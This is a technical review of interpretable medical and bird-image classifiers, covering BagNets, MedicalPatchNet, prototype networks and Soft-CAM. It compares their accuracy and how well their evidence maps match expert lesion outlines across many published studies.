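Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) later reported a larger evaluation in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*. They trained the sparse BagNet on 34,350 images to detect any retinopathy, including mild cases. They tested it on 6,956 images from the same American collection, known as Kaggle, and on ten collections from other countries without retraining. They describe its performance as comparable to that of a standard ResNet-50.

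The table gives the AUC of both networks. For collections with marked lesions, it also gives the localisation precision, which is the share of highlighted regions that contain a marked lesion. For ResNet-50, the highlighted regions come from Guided Backpropagation, a post-hoc method that traces the class score back to the pixels and keeps only positive signals.

| Collection | AUC, sparse BagNet | AUC, ResNet-50 | Precision, sparse BagNet | Precision, Guided Backpropagation |
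|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (internal test) | 0.904 | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.656 |
| IDRiD, India | 0.879 | 0.864 | 0.804 | 0.140 |
| E-Ophtha, France | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.656 | 0.030 |
| FGA-DR, UAE | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.872 | 0.336 |
| DIARETDB1, Finland | 0.931 | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.000 |
| DDR, China | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.249 |
| DR2, Brazil | 0.922 | 0.866 | – | – |
| APTOS, India | 0.995 | 0.972 | – | – |
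| FCM-UNA, Paraguay | 0.936 | 0.967 | – | – |
| Messidor-1, France | 0.943 | 0.954 | – | – |
| Messidor-2, France | 0.876 | 0.925 | – | – |

On the internal test, the difference in AUC is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The BagNet scored a healthy image above a diseased one in 9.6% of pairs, compared with 6.5% for ResNet-50. It detected 70.9% of the 1,838 diseased images, about 100 fewer than ResNet-50, which detected 76.5%. But it raised fewer false alarms, correctly classifying 97.7% of healthy images, compared with 96.7% for ResNet-50. The gap in overall accuracy was smaller, at 90.6% for the BagNet and 91.4% for ResNet-50, partly because about three quarters of the images are healthy.

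The BagNet does better on four of the ten external collections and ResNet-50 on six. The BagNet's average AUC is 0.914 and ResNet-50's is 0.911, but the BagNet's largest lead is on DIARETDB1, which contains only five healthy images. Without that collection, the averages are 0.912 for the BagNet and 0.922 for ResNet-50. "Comparable" is therefore a fair description of the external results, but it overstates the BagNet's performance on the internal test, especially since early retinopathy is the kind of task that should suit a BagNet best.

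### Do the highlighted regions contain lesions?

To measure localisation precision, Djoumessi and colleagues placed up to 12 patch-sized boxes on each image, around the points with the most evidence. Three ophthalmologists had marked lesions on 65 of the internal test images, 20 with mild and 45 with moderate disease. A box counted as correct if it contained any marked lesion.

The results table and the comparison with Guided Backpropagation give the BagNet's internal precision as 0.941, but the abstract and another passage give 0.960, with a confidence interval from 0.941 to 0.976. The lower figure may be a copying error, since it matches the lower end of the interval. Both figures are far above Guided Backpropagation's 0.656.

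Precision was much lower for mild disease (0.783) than for moderate disease (0.970). If the overall precision of 0.960 counts every box equally, only about 5% of the boxes came from mild cases. The overall figure is therefore a poor measure of precision on mild retinopathy, even though the network was meant for early detection.

The BagNet's precision on the external collections ranged from 0.656 to 0.965. The lowest value, on E-Ophtha, is probably an underestimate, because that collection has labels only for microaneurysms and exudates, so a box around a bleed would count as an error.

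The scores for Guided Backpropagation need more caution. On DIARETDB1 it scored exactly zero over 84 diseased images, although even randomly placed boxes should sometimes hit a lesion. Its score also depends heavily on how researchers select the regions. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) applied it to a ResNet-50 on the same 65 images, but divided each image into separate 33-by-33-pixel squares and scored the 15 brightest. Precision was then 0.38 instead of 0.656.

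Localisation precision does not measure how many lesions the map misses. One box covers about 0.4% of the image and 12 boxes at most 5%, so a map could have perfect precision and still miss most of the lesions. Djoumessi and colleagues chose not to measure missed lesions because the network's task was diagnosis, which does not require finding every lesion.

Two clinicians also examined 30 images that the BagNet had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The highlighted patches typically contained microaneurysms or exudates, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. Other patches showed unrelated abnormalities, such as opacities in the fluid of the eye. The maps made these errors easy to understand. The researchers then tested whether the maps also help ophthalmologists with screening.

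### Does the credit belong to the small patches?

The two models in the comparison with Guided Backpropagation differ in three ways: the BagNet has small receptive fields, an L1 penalty and a map that is part of its calculation, and the ResNet-50 has none of these. Djoumessi and Berens separated the effect of the penalty from that of the small receptive fields by training an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same kind of penalty on its class activation maps.

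| Map, with ResNet-50 as the network | Precision, fundus photographs | Precision, cross-sectional scans |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Class activation map, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Class activation map with penalty | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The second column of figures is for retinal scans of another condition, drusen (deposits under the retina). The penalty improved precision on both kinds of image without restricting the receptive field, and hardly affected accuracy. On the fundus photographs, the ordinary and penalised ResNet-50s both had an AUC of 0.923.

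So a substantial part of the sparse BagNet's success at finding lesions may come from the penalty. The 0.52 here and the BagNet's 0.941 cannot be compared to find out how much the small patches add, because they come from different measures. The small patches do guarantee that the evidence lies inside the highlighted region, whereas in the penalised ResNet-50 each cell of the map can still depend on the whole image.

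Djoumessi and Berens also ran a deletion test, which is similar to Brendel and Bethge's masking test but covers the highest-ranked squares one after another. A faster fall in the network's confidence suggests a more faithful map. On the fundus photographs, Guided Backpropagation did best in this test, although the penalised map agreed better with the ophthalmologists' marks. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that networks may use signals that clinicians do not recognise. But the deletion test is only a proxy for faithfulness. The penalised map did worse even though it adds up exactly to the network's logit, perhaps because covering one square changes the scores of distant cells.

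### Chest X-rays cut into separate patches

Retinal lesions are small, but many findings on a chest X-ray are not. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) tested whether local evidence is enough for these too. The model divides the X-ray into an 8 by 8 grid of patches, each 64 pixels wide, scores each patch separately with an ordinary network, EfficientNetV2-S, and averages the logits. Because a patient can have several conditions at once, it converts each label's logit into a separate probability, and these probabilities need not sum to one.

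The team trained MedicalPatchNet on 223,414 X-rays from the CheXpert collection, using only image-level labels. For comparison, they trained the same EfficientNetV2-S on whole images. The test set had 668 X-rays, with radiologists' outlines for ten of the 14 labels. On those ten labels, the mean AUC was 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the whole-image network.

Over all 14 labels the figures were 0.902 and 0.911. MedicalPatchNet therefore scored about 0.03 lower on average on the four labels without outlines, including pneumonia, where it did noticeably worse. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.815 with 64-pixel patches and 0.906 with 256-pixel patches. This suggests that detecting pneumonia requires a wider view, but the estimate is rough because the test set contains only about 14 cases.

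Patch size had little effect on accuracy for most labels. As the patches grew from 64 pixels to the whole image, mean AUROC stayed between 0.900 and 0.911, and AUROC for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers stayed between 0.966 and 0.971. The result also held with another base network, ConvNeXt, which scored 0.903 on the ten labels both with and without the division into patches. Larger patches give a coarser map, so small ones are better where accuracy is equal.

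The gap was wider on everyday photographs, which can contain several kinds of object. After 30 rounds of training, the AUROC was 0.959 with patches and 0.974 without. The network found 64% of the object labels with patches and 81% without. This supports the view that restricted networks are better suited to medical images than to everyday photographs.

Some diagnoses depend on several parts of the image. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, which often appears as an enlarged heart together with cloudy areas in both lungs. MedicalPatchNet can add up these signs, but it cannot give one more weight when the other is present. Some researchers add a component that relates distant patches, as in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025).

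### How well the X-ray maps match radiologists' outlines

Wienholt and colleagues measured the hit rate, the share of cases in which the most highlighted pixel lies inside the radiologist's outline. They tested two versions of their map, one that uses the raw patch logits and one that multiplies them by the predicted probability of the finding. The table shows results for seven of the ten findings.

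| Finding | Raw map | Scaled map | Grad-CAM | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.395 | 0.493 | 0.424 | 0.559 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.308 | 0.718 |
| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Lung lesion | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
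| Mean of all ten | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The raw map has the highest mean of the automatic methods, but it beats Grad-CAM on only four of the ten findings. Much of its lead comes from lung lesions (about 14 test cases) and collapsed lungs (about 10). Without these two findings, the lead shrinks from 0.109 to about 0.02. The scaled map has a slightly lower mean but beats Grad-CAM on nine findings, which is stronger evidence of an improvement over Grad-CAM. Both maps score far below the radiologist.

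Multiplying a whole map by one number cannot change which point is brightest, so this alone doesn't explain the different hit rates. The team can smooth a map by shifting the image several times, running the network on each copy and averaging the results. Scaling then gives more weight to the copies with higher probabilities, which is probably why the two versions differ. A smoothed map describes the average over these copies, so only the original 8 by 8 grid describes a single prediction exactly.

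The size of the finding also matters. For fluid around the lungs, MedicalPatchNet's hit rate was 0.788 when the outline was larger than the median and 0.345 when it was smaller, though a larger outline is easier to hit by chance. The median outline covers almost 10% of the image, far more than a microaneurysm covers in a fundus photograph.

A second measure, intersection over union, compares the whole highlighted area with the outline. It divides the area they share by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. Across true positives, false positives and false negatives, the scaled map scored highest, at 0.069, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.054. A true positive here means that the finding is present and the method highlights some region, even the wrong one. On true positives alone, Grad-CAM++ scored highest, at 0.238, and the scaled map scored 0.168.

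The results for fluid around the lungs show how this can happen. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.183 on true positives but 0.033 when false positives and false negatives were included, each counted as zero. The second score is 18% of the first, which matches the share of test images that show the condition, so Grad-CAM++ must have highlighted a region in almost every image, healthy or not. The scaled map's score fell much less, from 0.221 to 0.109.

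MedicalPatchNet's overall lead thus comes largely from highlighting fewer regions where there is no disease. When the disease is present, Grad-CAM++ usually covers more of the diseased area. Wienholt and colleagues consider the overall score more relevant to clinics because false highlights can mislead a doctor. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis and wants to see the extent of the disease would care more about the score for cases where it is present.

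### When a correct map scores badly

Agreement with an expert's outline is a poor test of an explanation if the network bases its decision on something outside that outline. Wienholt and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about laterality markers, the small letters "L" and "R" that mark the patient's left and right sides on an X-ray. If every X-ray with a fracture carried an "R" and every X-ray without one carried an "L", a network could learn to classify every image correctly from the letter alone.

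Suppose we have two methods of explaining this network. Method A highlights the letter, and method B highlights a random piece of bone. If the radiologist's outline covers 5% of the visible bone in each of 100 images with fractures, method B will hit the fracture about five times, for a hit rate of 0.05. Method A will score zero, although only method A correctly shows what the network used. A radiologist who judged the maps by eye might also prefer method B, since one would look for a fracture in bone.

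Earlier studies had found networks that relied on such markers to detect pneumonia and COVID-19. This reliance also affects what a localisation score means. When a post-hoc map misses the lesion, either the network used something else or the map is wrong about the network, and the score doesn't show which. A restricted network's map is exact, so a highlighted region away from the lesion shows that the network found evidence there. Its score therefore measures how far the network's evidence agrees with the expert's.

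An evidence map can disagree with a radiologist's outline even when the network isn't relying on a shortcut. Radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, but a network may use only its edges, so the map's brightest point can lie just outside the outline.

One published example does show a shortcut. MedicalPatchNet wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Its map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. Many patients with a tube have or recently had a pneumothorax, so the tube predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. A network that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, who need help most.

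Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, applied to the whole-image network, also highlighted the tube, though MedicalPatchNet's map showed its course most clearly. So a restricted network was not necessary to find this shortcut. Another weakness of localisation scores is that a map highlighting the tube may count as a hit, since doctors place the tube in the space where the air collects.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested more systematically whether the maps detect shortcuts. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge) to some or all of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. They then looked only at test images for which adding the artefact changed the prediction, so they knew the network used it. Their main score was the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels with the highest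 values in the map.

Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut, so its maps could not reveal the shortcut. The two best methods were SHAP, which estimates the effect of hiding different combinations of regions, and Attri-Net, a classifier that builds its prediction from its own maps. SHAP did very well on the tags but poorly on the lines. Sun and colleagues did not test a restricted network, so the argument that such networks expose shortcuts in X-rays relies on their architecture and on individual examples like the chest tube.

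Some shortcuts still do not show up in MedicalPatchNet's map. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that a bias affecting the whole image, like the scanner grain in the earlier example, leaves the map nearly uniform. The map also does not show which feature within a patch was responsible. Djoumessi and colleagues addressed this problem for retinal scans with Proto-BagNet, a network that compares patches with stored examples.

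### Looking for signs that doctors do not know

For some tasks, experts cannot outline the relevant regions because they do not know what the network is using. For example, neural networks can tell from a fundus photograph whether the eye belongs to a man or a woman, which ophthalmologists consider nearly impossible. *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues, 2021) used a BagNet with 33-pixel patches to find which parts of the image contain this information.

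The BagNet was about as accurate as Inception-v3, an ordinary network with a very large receptive field. Local features are therefore enough for the task, which doesn't require measuring, say, the distance between two landmarks. Most of the evidence came from patches around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, which mostly favoured "male", and patches around the macula, the area of sharpest vision, which mostly favoured "female".

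A class activation map from Inception-v3 could not have supported the same conclusion, because each of its cells can depend on the whole image. With the BagNet's map, researchers can limit the search for a physical difference to small areas that they can measure.

The map does not show what to measure, since the evidence near the optic disc could lie in the disc's colour, its edge or the vessels that cross it. Ilanchezian and colleagues leave this open. In a later thesis, *Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology* (2025), Ilanchezian turned to counterfactual images for retinal diseases, which are photographs altered to show what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. Such an image can suggest, for instance, that a vessel's width matters, whereas a BagNet map would only mark the area around the vessel.

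A hypothesis from any method needs a separate test on the eyes themselves. VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) describes how a Canadian team led by Oruç drew hypotheses about male and female retinas from a convolutional network trained on the same task, then tested 14 of them. Nine showed a significant difference, and five held up when the team checked again.

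## Small receptive fields in prototype networks

A BagNet's evidence map shows where the network found evidence, but the reader has to guess what that evidence was. Prototype networks try to fill this gap by comparing parts of an image with stored parts of training images. An explanation can then point to a bird's wing and show the stored wing it resembles. Most of these networks compute their features with an ordinary stack of convolutional layers, called the backbone. The backbone's final units can depend on the whole image, so it is unclear which part of the image the network compared.

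### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

The model for most of this work is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained to tell apart 200 species of birds. A backbone such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34 turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of 128 to 512 numbers at each position. A prototype is a list of the same length, and each species has ten of them. The network measures the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 positions, then converts it into a similarity:

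```
similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )
```

The tiny constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity in the grid. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, and the best match for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

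The logit for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. Training starts with a weight of 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The last stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on ruling species out. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one prototype with a score of 6.499 and the wing matched another with 4.392. With weights of 1, these two matches add 10.891 to the logit.

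A learned prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. During training, Chen and colleagues therefore replace each prototype with the nearest list of features from a training image of the same species. The network can then show a piece of that image next to a new photograph to support the claim that "this looks like that". On photographs cropped to the bird, the network's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same backbone without prototypes.

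ProtoPNet's logit is an exact sum of contributions from its prototypes. It does not divide among image patches as a BagNet's logit does, because only the best match to each prototype counts.

### Why the box can mislead

To show which part of a photograph matched a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph. They then draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of the enlarged map's values. Carmichael and colleagues object to both steps.

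Enlarging the map assumes, as with a class activation map, that each cell describes the area beneath it. Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the grid's rows and columns inside the network would destroy this correspondence. The logits would stay the same, because the network takes the maximum over all positions, but the box would move to the wrong place. Real backbones do not swap rows and columns, so the example shows only that ProtoPNet's calculation does not guarantee that the box marks the right pixels. Enlargement also adds false detail by spreading 49 values over 50,176 pixels.

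The box also has no connection with the receptive field. In most backbones researchers had used, every position in the grid depends on every pixel, so Carmichael and colleagues ask whether a match can fairly be attributed to about 5% of the image. The box can be too large as well as too small. If two distant positions match a prototype almost equally well, the box stretches across both, although the network used only the better one.

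They measure locality by the mean receptive field, the share of the image that a grid position can depend on, averaged over all positions. They say the lowest value among the backbones in earlier work is about 70%, for VGG-19, but their own results table lists 52.5% for VGG-16, which Chen and colleagues also tested. VGG-16's field is 212 pixels wide, nearly the full width of the image, but for most positions part of it extends beyond the border. Even at 52.5%, the field covers about ten times the area that the 5% rule suggests.

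### Changing the pixels outside the box

When a receptive field covers the whole image, distant pixels could influence a match, but they may not. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do. For each test photograph, the researchers took the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10% of its map. They then searched for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would weaken the match. If the box contained everything the network had compared, no change outside it could weaken the match.

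| Network | Backbone | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | VGG-16 | 7.0% | 71.0% | 64.9% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet with extra training | ResNet-34 | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The similarity fell less with VGG-16, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to its narrower receptive field. But it fell even less in TesNet, a later prototype network, which had the same ResNet-34 backbone as the first ProtoPNet. They suspect that TesNet is more robust because it measures similarity differently. The size of the receptive field therefore limits how much outside influence is possible, and other parts of the design determine how much occurs.

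The drops in accuracy are weaker evidence against the boxes, because the changes covered most of the photograph, including areas that other prototypes may have matched correctly. The test also used the most harmful changes a search could find, so ordinary differences in background probably matter less.

The extra training in the last row runs the network on each image a second time with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalizes any change in the similarity map. It also covers random rectangles of the training images or fills them with noise. This greatly reduces the influence of pixels outside the region but doesn't change the receptive field, so a match in a new image may still depend on them.

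### PixPNet: a limited field and an exact box

Carmichael and colleagues' PixPNet keeps ProtoPNet's comparison with prototypes but limits the backbone's receptive field. It draws that field as the box marking the part of the image that matched a prototype.

An algorithm first traces the connections through a network, layer by layer, and records exactly which pixels each unit depends on. Unlike the formula of Araujo and colleagues, it does not require parallel paths to be aligned. PixPNet then colours a heatmap by assigning each similarity score to every pixel in the receptive field that produced it. Where fields overlap, a pixel keeps the highest score, which matches the network's own use of the maximum. A weighting also makes the centre of each field brighter than its edges, but this does not move the box.

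To find suitable backbones, the researchers cut off many pre-trained networks at different layers and trained a new classifier on each, using a small subset of ImageNet. They were looking for a "Goldilocks" zone, in which the receptive field is small enough to show a recognisable part of an object and large enough for good accuracy. For PixPNet, they used the candidates with the best accuracy for their receptive field size.

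The table shows results on whole bird photographs. The last two columns give the share of pixels needed to recover the original similarity, so a lower figure is better. The test starts with random noise and restores the photograph's pixels in order of their heatmap values.

| Backbone | Mean receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PixPNet map | Pixels needed, enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
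| VGG-11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3% | 72.9% | 11.2% | 30.5% |
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 78.1% | 29.5% | 99.2% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

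The corrected map identifies the important pixels sooner than the enlarged map with every backbone. For VGG-19 cut at the fourth pooling layer, with the enlarged map as the guide, nearly the whole photograph had to be restored before the similarity recovered.

Accuracy keeps rising with field size in these results, so the designer has to trade some accuracy for a smaller field. Shrinking the field from 22.8% to 9.7% lowers accuracy by only 1.8 points. Field size isn't the only influence, since a ResNet-18 cut at a field of 15.4% reached only 57.2% accuracy, far below VGG-16 with almost the same field.

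Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet improves interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy". But their most accurate version, at 81.8%, has a mean receptive field of 100% of the image, which is the fault they criticise. Even the smallest field in the table, in VGG-11, is 70 pixels wide and has 4.5 times the area of a BagNet-33 patch.

PixPNet still compares well with the original ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues reported 72.7% accuracy for a single ProtoPNet with VGG-19 on uncropped photographs, about the same as PixPNet with an 8.3% receptive field. PixPNet with all of VGG-19's convolutional layers reached 80.1%, so the other changes to the model and its training must have helped. The original figures may also be too high, because Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's published code used accuracy on the test images to guide training.

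PixPNet also makes explanations shorter. It computes a class's logit by adding up the similarities to that class's own ten prototypes, without weights, so a full explanation of the logit has 10 numbers. In ProtoPNet, a full explanation has 4,000, because each logit depends on 2,000 similarities and a weight for each.

### Proto-BagNet: prototypes 33 pixels wide

Djoumessi and colleagues built Proto-BagNet on a BagNet-33 backbone and trained it to detect drusen in cross-sectional retinal scans 496 pixels wide. It has five prototypes for healthy scans and five for diseased ones. Because drusen can occur in several places, the network averages the five best matches to each prototype instead of using only the best one. Penalties during training encourage sparse similarity maps and discourage duplicate prototypes.

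The test set had 498 scans, about half of them with drusen.

| Network | Accuracy | Share of diseased scans detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Proto-BagNet | 0.968 | 0.940 | 0.992 |

Djoumessi and colleagues' model made 16 errors, for an accuracy of 0.968, while ProtoPNet made one, although the researchers call these results comparable. The small patches explain only part of the gap, since the plain BagNet made six errors. The researchers acknowledge that some of their design choices and penalties compete with accuracy. They also describe drusen detection as a solved task, which makes it convenient for studying explanations but doesn't show how much accuracy the method would lose on a harder task.

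An ophthalmologist had marked the drusen on 40 test scans. On average, 84% of the patches that best matched the disease prototypes contained a marked lesion, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A clinician also looked at the five disease prototypes without their surroundings and described each as a recognisable form of drusen, such as "soft drusen". These descriptions are encouraging, but they come from one person and cover only five images.

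To check that the network used only the patches it displayed, the researchers hid everything except the five best matches to each prototype. At most 22% of the scan stayed visible, yet the AUC was nearly unchanged (0.9918 and 0.9916). The small receptive field guarantees most of this result, because hiding the rest of the scan cannot lower a prototype's score. Masking could raise the score if a blank area or a mask edge matched the prototype better, but the test shows that this rarely affected the outcome.

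When Djoumessi and colleagues applied ProtoPNet's top-5% rule to Proto-BagNet, the rectangle surrounded almost the entire retina in the scans, because good matches lay far apart. A small receptive field therefore helps the reader only if the software outlines that field, rather than drawing one box around all the good matches.

### Similar to the network, different to a person

A correct box shows which two patches the network scored as similar but not why, and a person may see no resemblance between them. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this mismatch between computed and perceived similarity in ProtoPNets with three different backbones.

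In their first experiment, they chose a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head, then added noise too faint for people to notice. The network now matched the bird's stomach to the head prototype, with an even higher similarity in their example. It still named the right species, so a user would have seen a correct answer with an absurd explanation.

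In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of an attack. They strongly compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen when photographs come from different sources, and the network learned to use the traces of compression. Similarities to its prototypes dropped sharply when it received the uncompressed version of a test photograph, even though the two versions look almost the same to a person. The explanation showed matching bird parts in both cases and did not indicate that compression mattered.

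A small receptive field would not prevent either failure. Faint noise can also alter the features of a small patch, and JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which fit inside a patch of 33 by 33. Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet more robust by training it on altered images, but it became less accurate.

### Prototype networks in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have recognised the locality problem, but few have adopted small receptive fields. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) write that recent prototype models still combine large networks with simple post-hoc maps, and that limiting a prototype's receptive field "is not well studied". Their own method uses a segmentation model to outline the objects and parts in a photograph. It then crops a rectangle around each outline, enlarges the crop and runs the backbone on each one separately.

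A match in ProtoMask can depend only on pixels inside one crop. This guarantee is looser than BagNet's, because a crop can be large and the segmentation model uses the whole photograph to decide where the crops lie. ProtoMask's accuracy on birds was 73.0% with the better of two segmentation models and 60.1% with the other, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the segmentation. A ProtoPNet that Meinert and colleagues trained on uncropped photographs reached 63.5%.

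*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) keeps the receptive field large and traces each similarity score back to the pixels. The network compares whole images with stored training images, using layers designed so that the calculation for any one image reduces to a single matrix multiplication. Each pixel's contribution can be read from that matrix, and the contributions add up to the score. But the matrix depends on the image, so changing one region can alter the contributions of distant ones, unlike in a BagNet.

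Other recent work focuses on different faults. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, try to stop a class's prototypes from all showing the same part, and *OPAL* (2026) simplifies training by fixing the prototypes in advance. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, also aim for more varied prototypes and reach 88.4% on cropped bird photographs with a ResNet-50. They state that the best-matching grid position "precisely localizes" the part in the image, an assumption that Carmichael and colleagues had rejected three years earlier. One of their training penalties favours maps with a few bright cells, but it does not limit which pixels each cell depends on.

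## Models that add wider context back

Some labels depend on the relationship between distant parts of an image, such as the enlarged heart and cloudy lungs in Wienholt and colleagues' pulmonary congestion example. Several designs let distant parts influence one another and still give the reader a map. All of them weaken BagNet's guarantees that the patch logits add up to the image's logit and that each patch logit depends only on its own patch.

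### Why an average cannot require two signs together

Suppose every image contains two dots, too far apart for any patch to see both, and the correct label is "yes" only if one dot is red and the other blue. A blank image has a logit of c. A red dot changes the logit by r and a blue dot changes it by b, wherever they are. The logits are then:

```
one red, one blue:   c + r + b
two red:             c + 2r
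two blue:            c + 2b
```

The logit for the mixed image lies halfway between those for the two single-colour images, so at least one of them scores as high as the mixed image or higher. No threshold can therefore give all three the right label. More training or more weights would not help, because the limit comes from the addition.

If no image contains two dots of the same colour, an average can label every image correctly. With c = −3 and r = b = 2, a blank image scores −3, a single dot −1 and the mixed pair +1, so a threshold of zero works. But the red dot still adds 2 when it is alone, so the map cannot show that it matters only when a dot of the other colour is present. The method also fails when the amounts vary. If a moderately enlarged heart and moderately cloudy lungs each add 2, a hugely enlarged heart that adds 4 gives the same score with clear lungs.

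Prototype networks such as PixPNet avoid this problem. They keep only the best match to each prototype, so a second red dot adds nothing and the mixed pair can score highest. But the combined effect of distant changes is then no longer the sum of their separate effects.

Djoumessi and colleagues name large lesions as a weakness of their sparse BagNet in advanced retinopathy. This is a different problem from combining distant signs. Wider patches may be enough for a large lesion, as they seemed to be for pneumonia in MedicalPatchNet, but a patch would have to cover nearly the whole image to include two signs on opposite sides.

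### Soft-CAM keeps the sum and the wide field

Soft-CAM drops the restriction to small patches. Djoumessi and Berens take an ordinary ResNet-50 or VGG-16 and replace its final layers with 1 by 1 convolutions, which compute a score for each class at every grid position. The network averages each class's scores to get its logit, so the contributions from all positions sum exactly to the logit.

ResNet-50 already ends in an average and one linear layer, so without a penalty the result is the same as a class activation map. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers with non-linear steps between them, so the change produces a different model.

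On chest X-rays, ResNet-50's accuracy at detecting pneumonia fell from 95.3% to 94.2% after the change, while VGG-16's rose from 95.2% to 95.7%. The drop for ResNet-50 is probably due to chance differences between training runs, since the two versions can represent exactly the same functions.

Clinicians had drawn boxes around the pneumonia in the X-rays. Djoumessi and Berens measured what share of a map's positive evidence fell inside the box and how fully that evidence covered the box. They also tried penalizing the map with the L1 penalty from the sparse BagNet and with a ridge penalty, which shrinks values without forcing them to zero.

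| Map, with ResNet-50 | Share of evidence inside the box | Coverage of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.252 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.470 | 0.318 |
| Soft-CAM, no penalty | 0.526 | 0.251 |
| Soft-CAM, L1 penalty | 0.654 | 0.182 |
| Soft-CAM, ridge penalty | 0.440 | 0.316 |

Soft-CAM without a penalty matches Grad-CAM almost exactly, as expected, since the two methods compute nearly the same thing on this network. The L1 penalty produced the gain in precision, but it also made Soft-CAM cover less of the disease. According to the paper, all versions of Soft-CAM generally beat the post-hoc methods, but on ResNet-50 the ridge version is slightly worse than the post-hoc method ScoreCAM on both measures.

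The maps are also coarse. A 512-pixel image gives a 16-by-16 grid, so each cell is drawn as a 32-pixel square even though it can depend on most of the image. The paper doesn't include a network with a restricted receptive field, so it doesn't show what small patches would have improved or made worse.

### Attention between the patches and the map

*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* starts from a BagNet-33 and adds self-attention before the evidence map. The BagNet computes features for every patch. The attention module then mixes these features within windows of 10 by 10 positions, at full and at half resolution, and adds the results. A 1 by 1 convolution turns the mixed features into class scores, which the network averages. A second version uses ResNet-50 in place of BagNet.

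The researchers tested the models on five grades of diabetic retinopathy and six stages of age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina that often has larger lesions. Kappa measures agreement with the reference grades, corrected for chance.

| Network | Retinopathy, accuracy | Retinopathy, kappa | Macular degeneration, accuracy | Macular degeneration, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
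| BagNet-33 | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.882 |
| BagNet-33 with attention | 0.860 | 0.838 | 0.768 | 0.895 |
| The same with L1 penalty | 0.853 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 0.905 |
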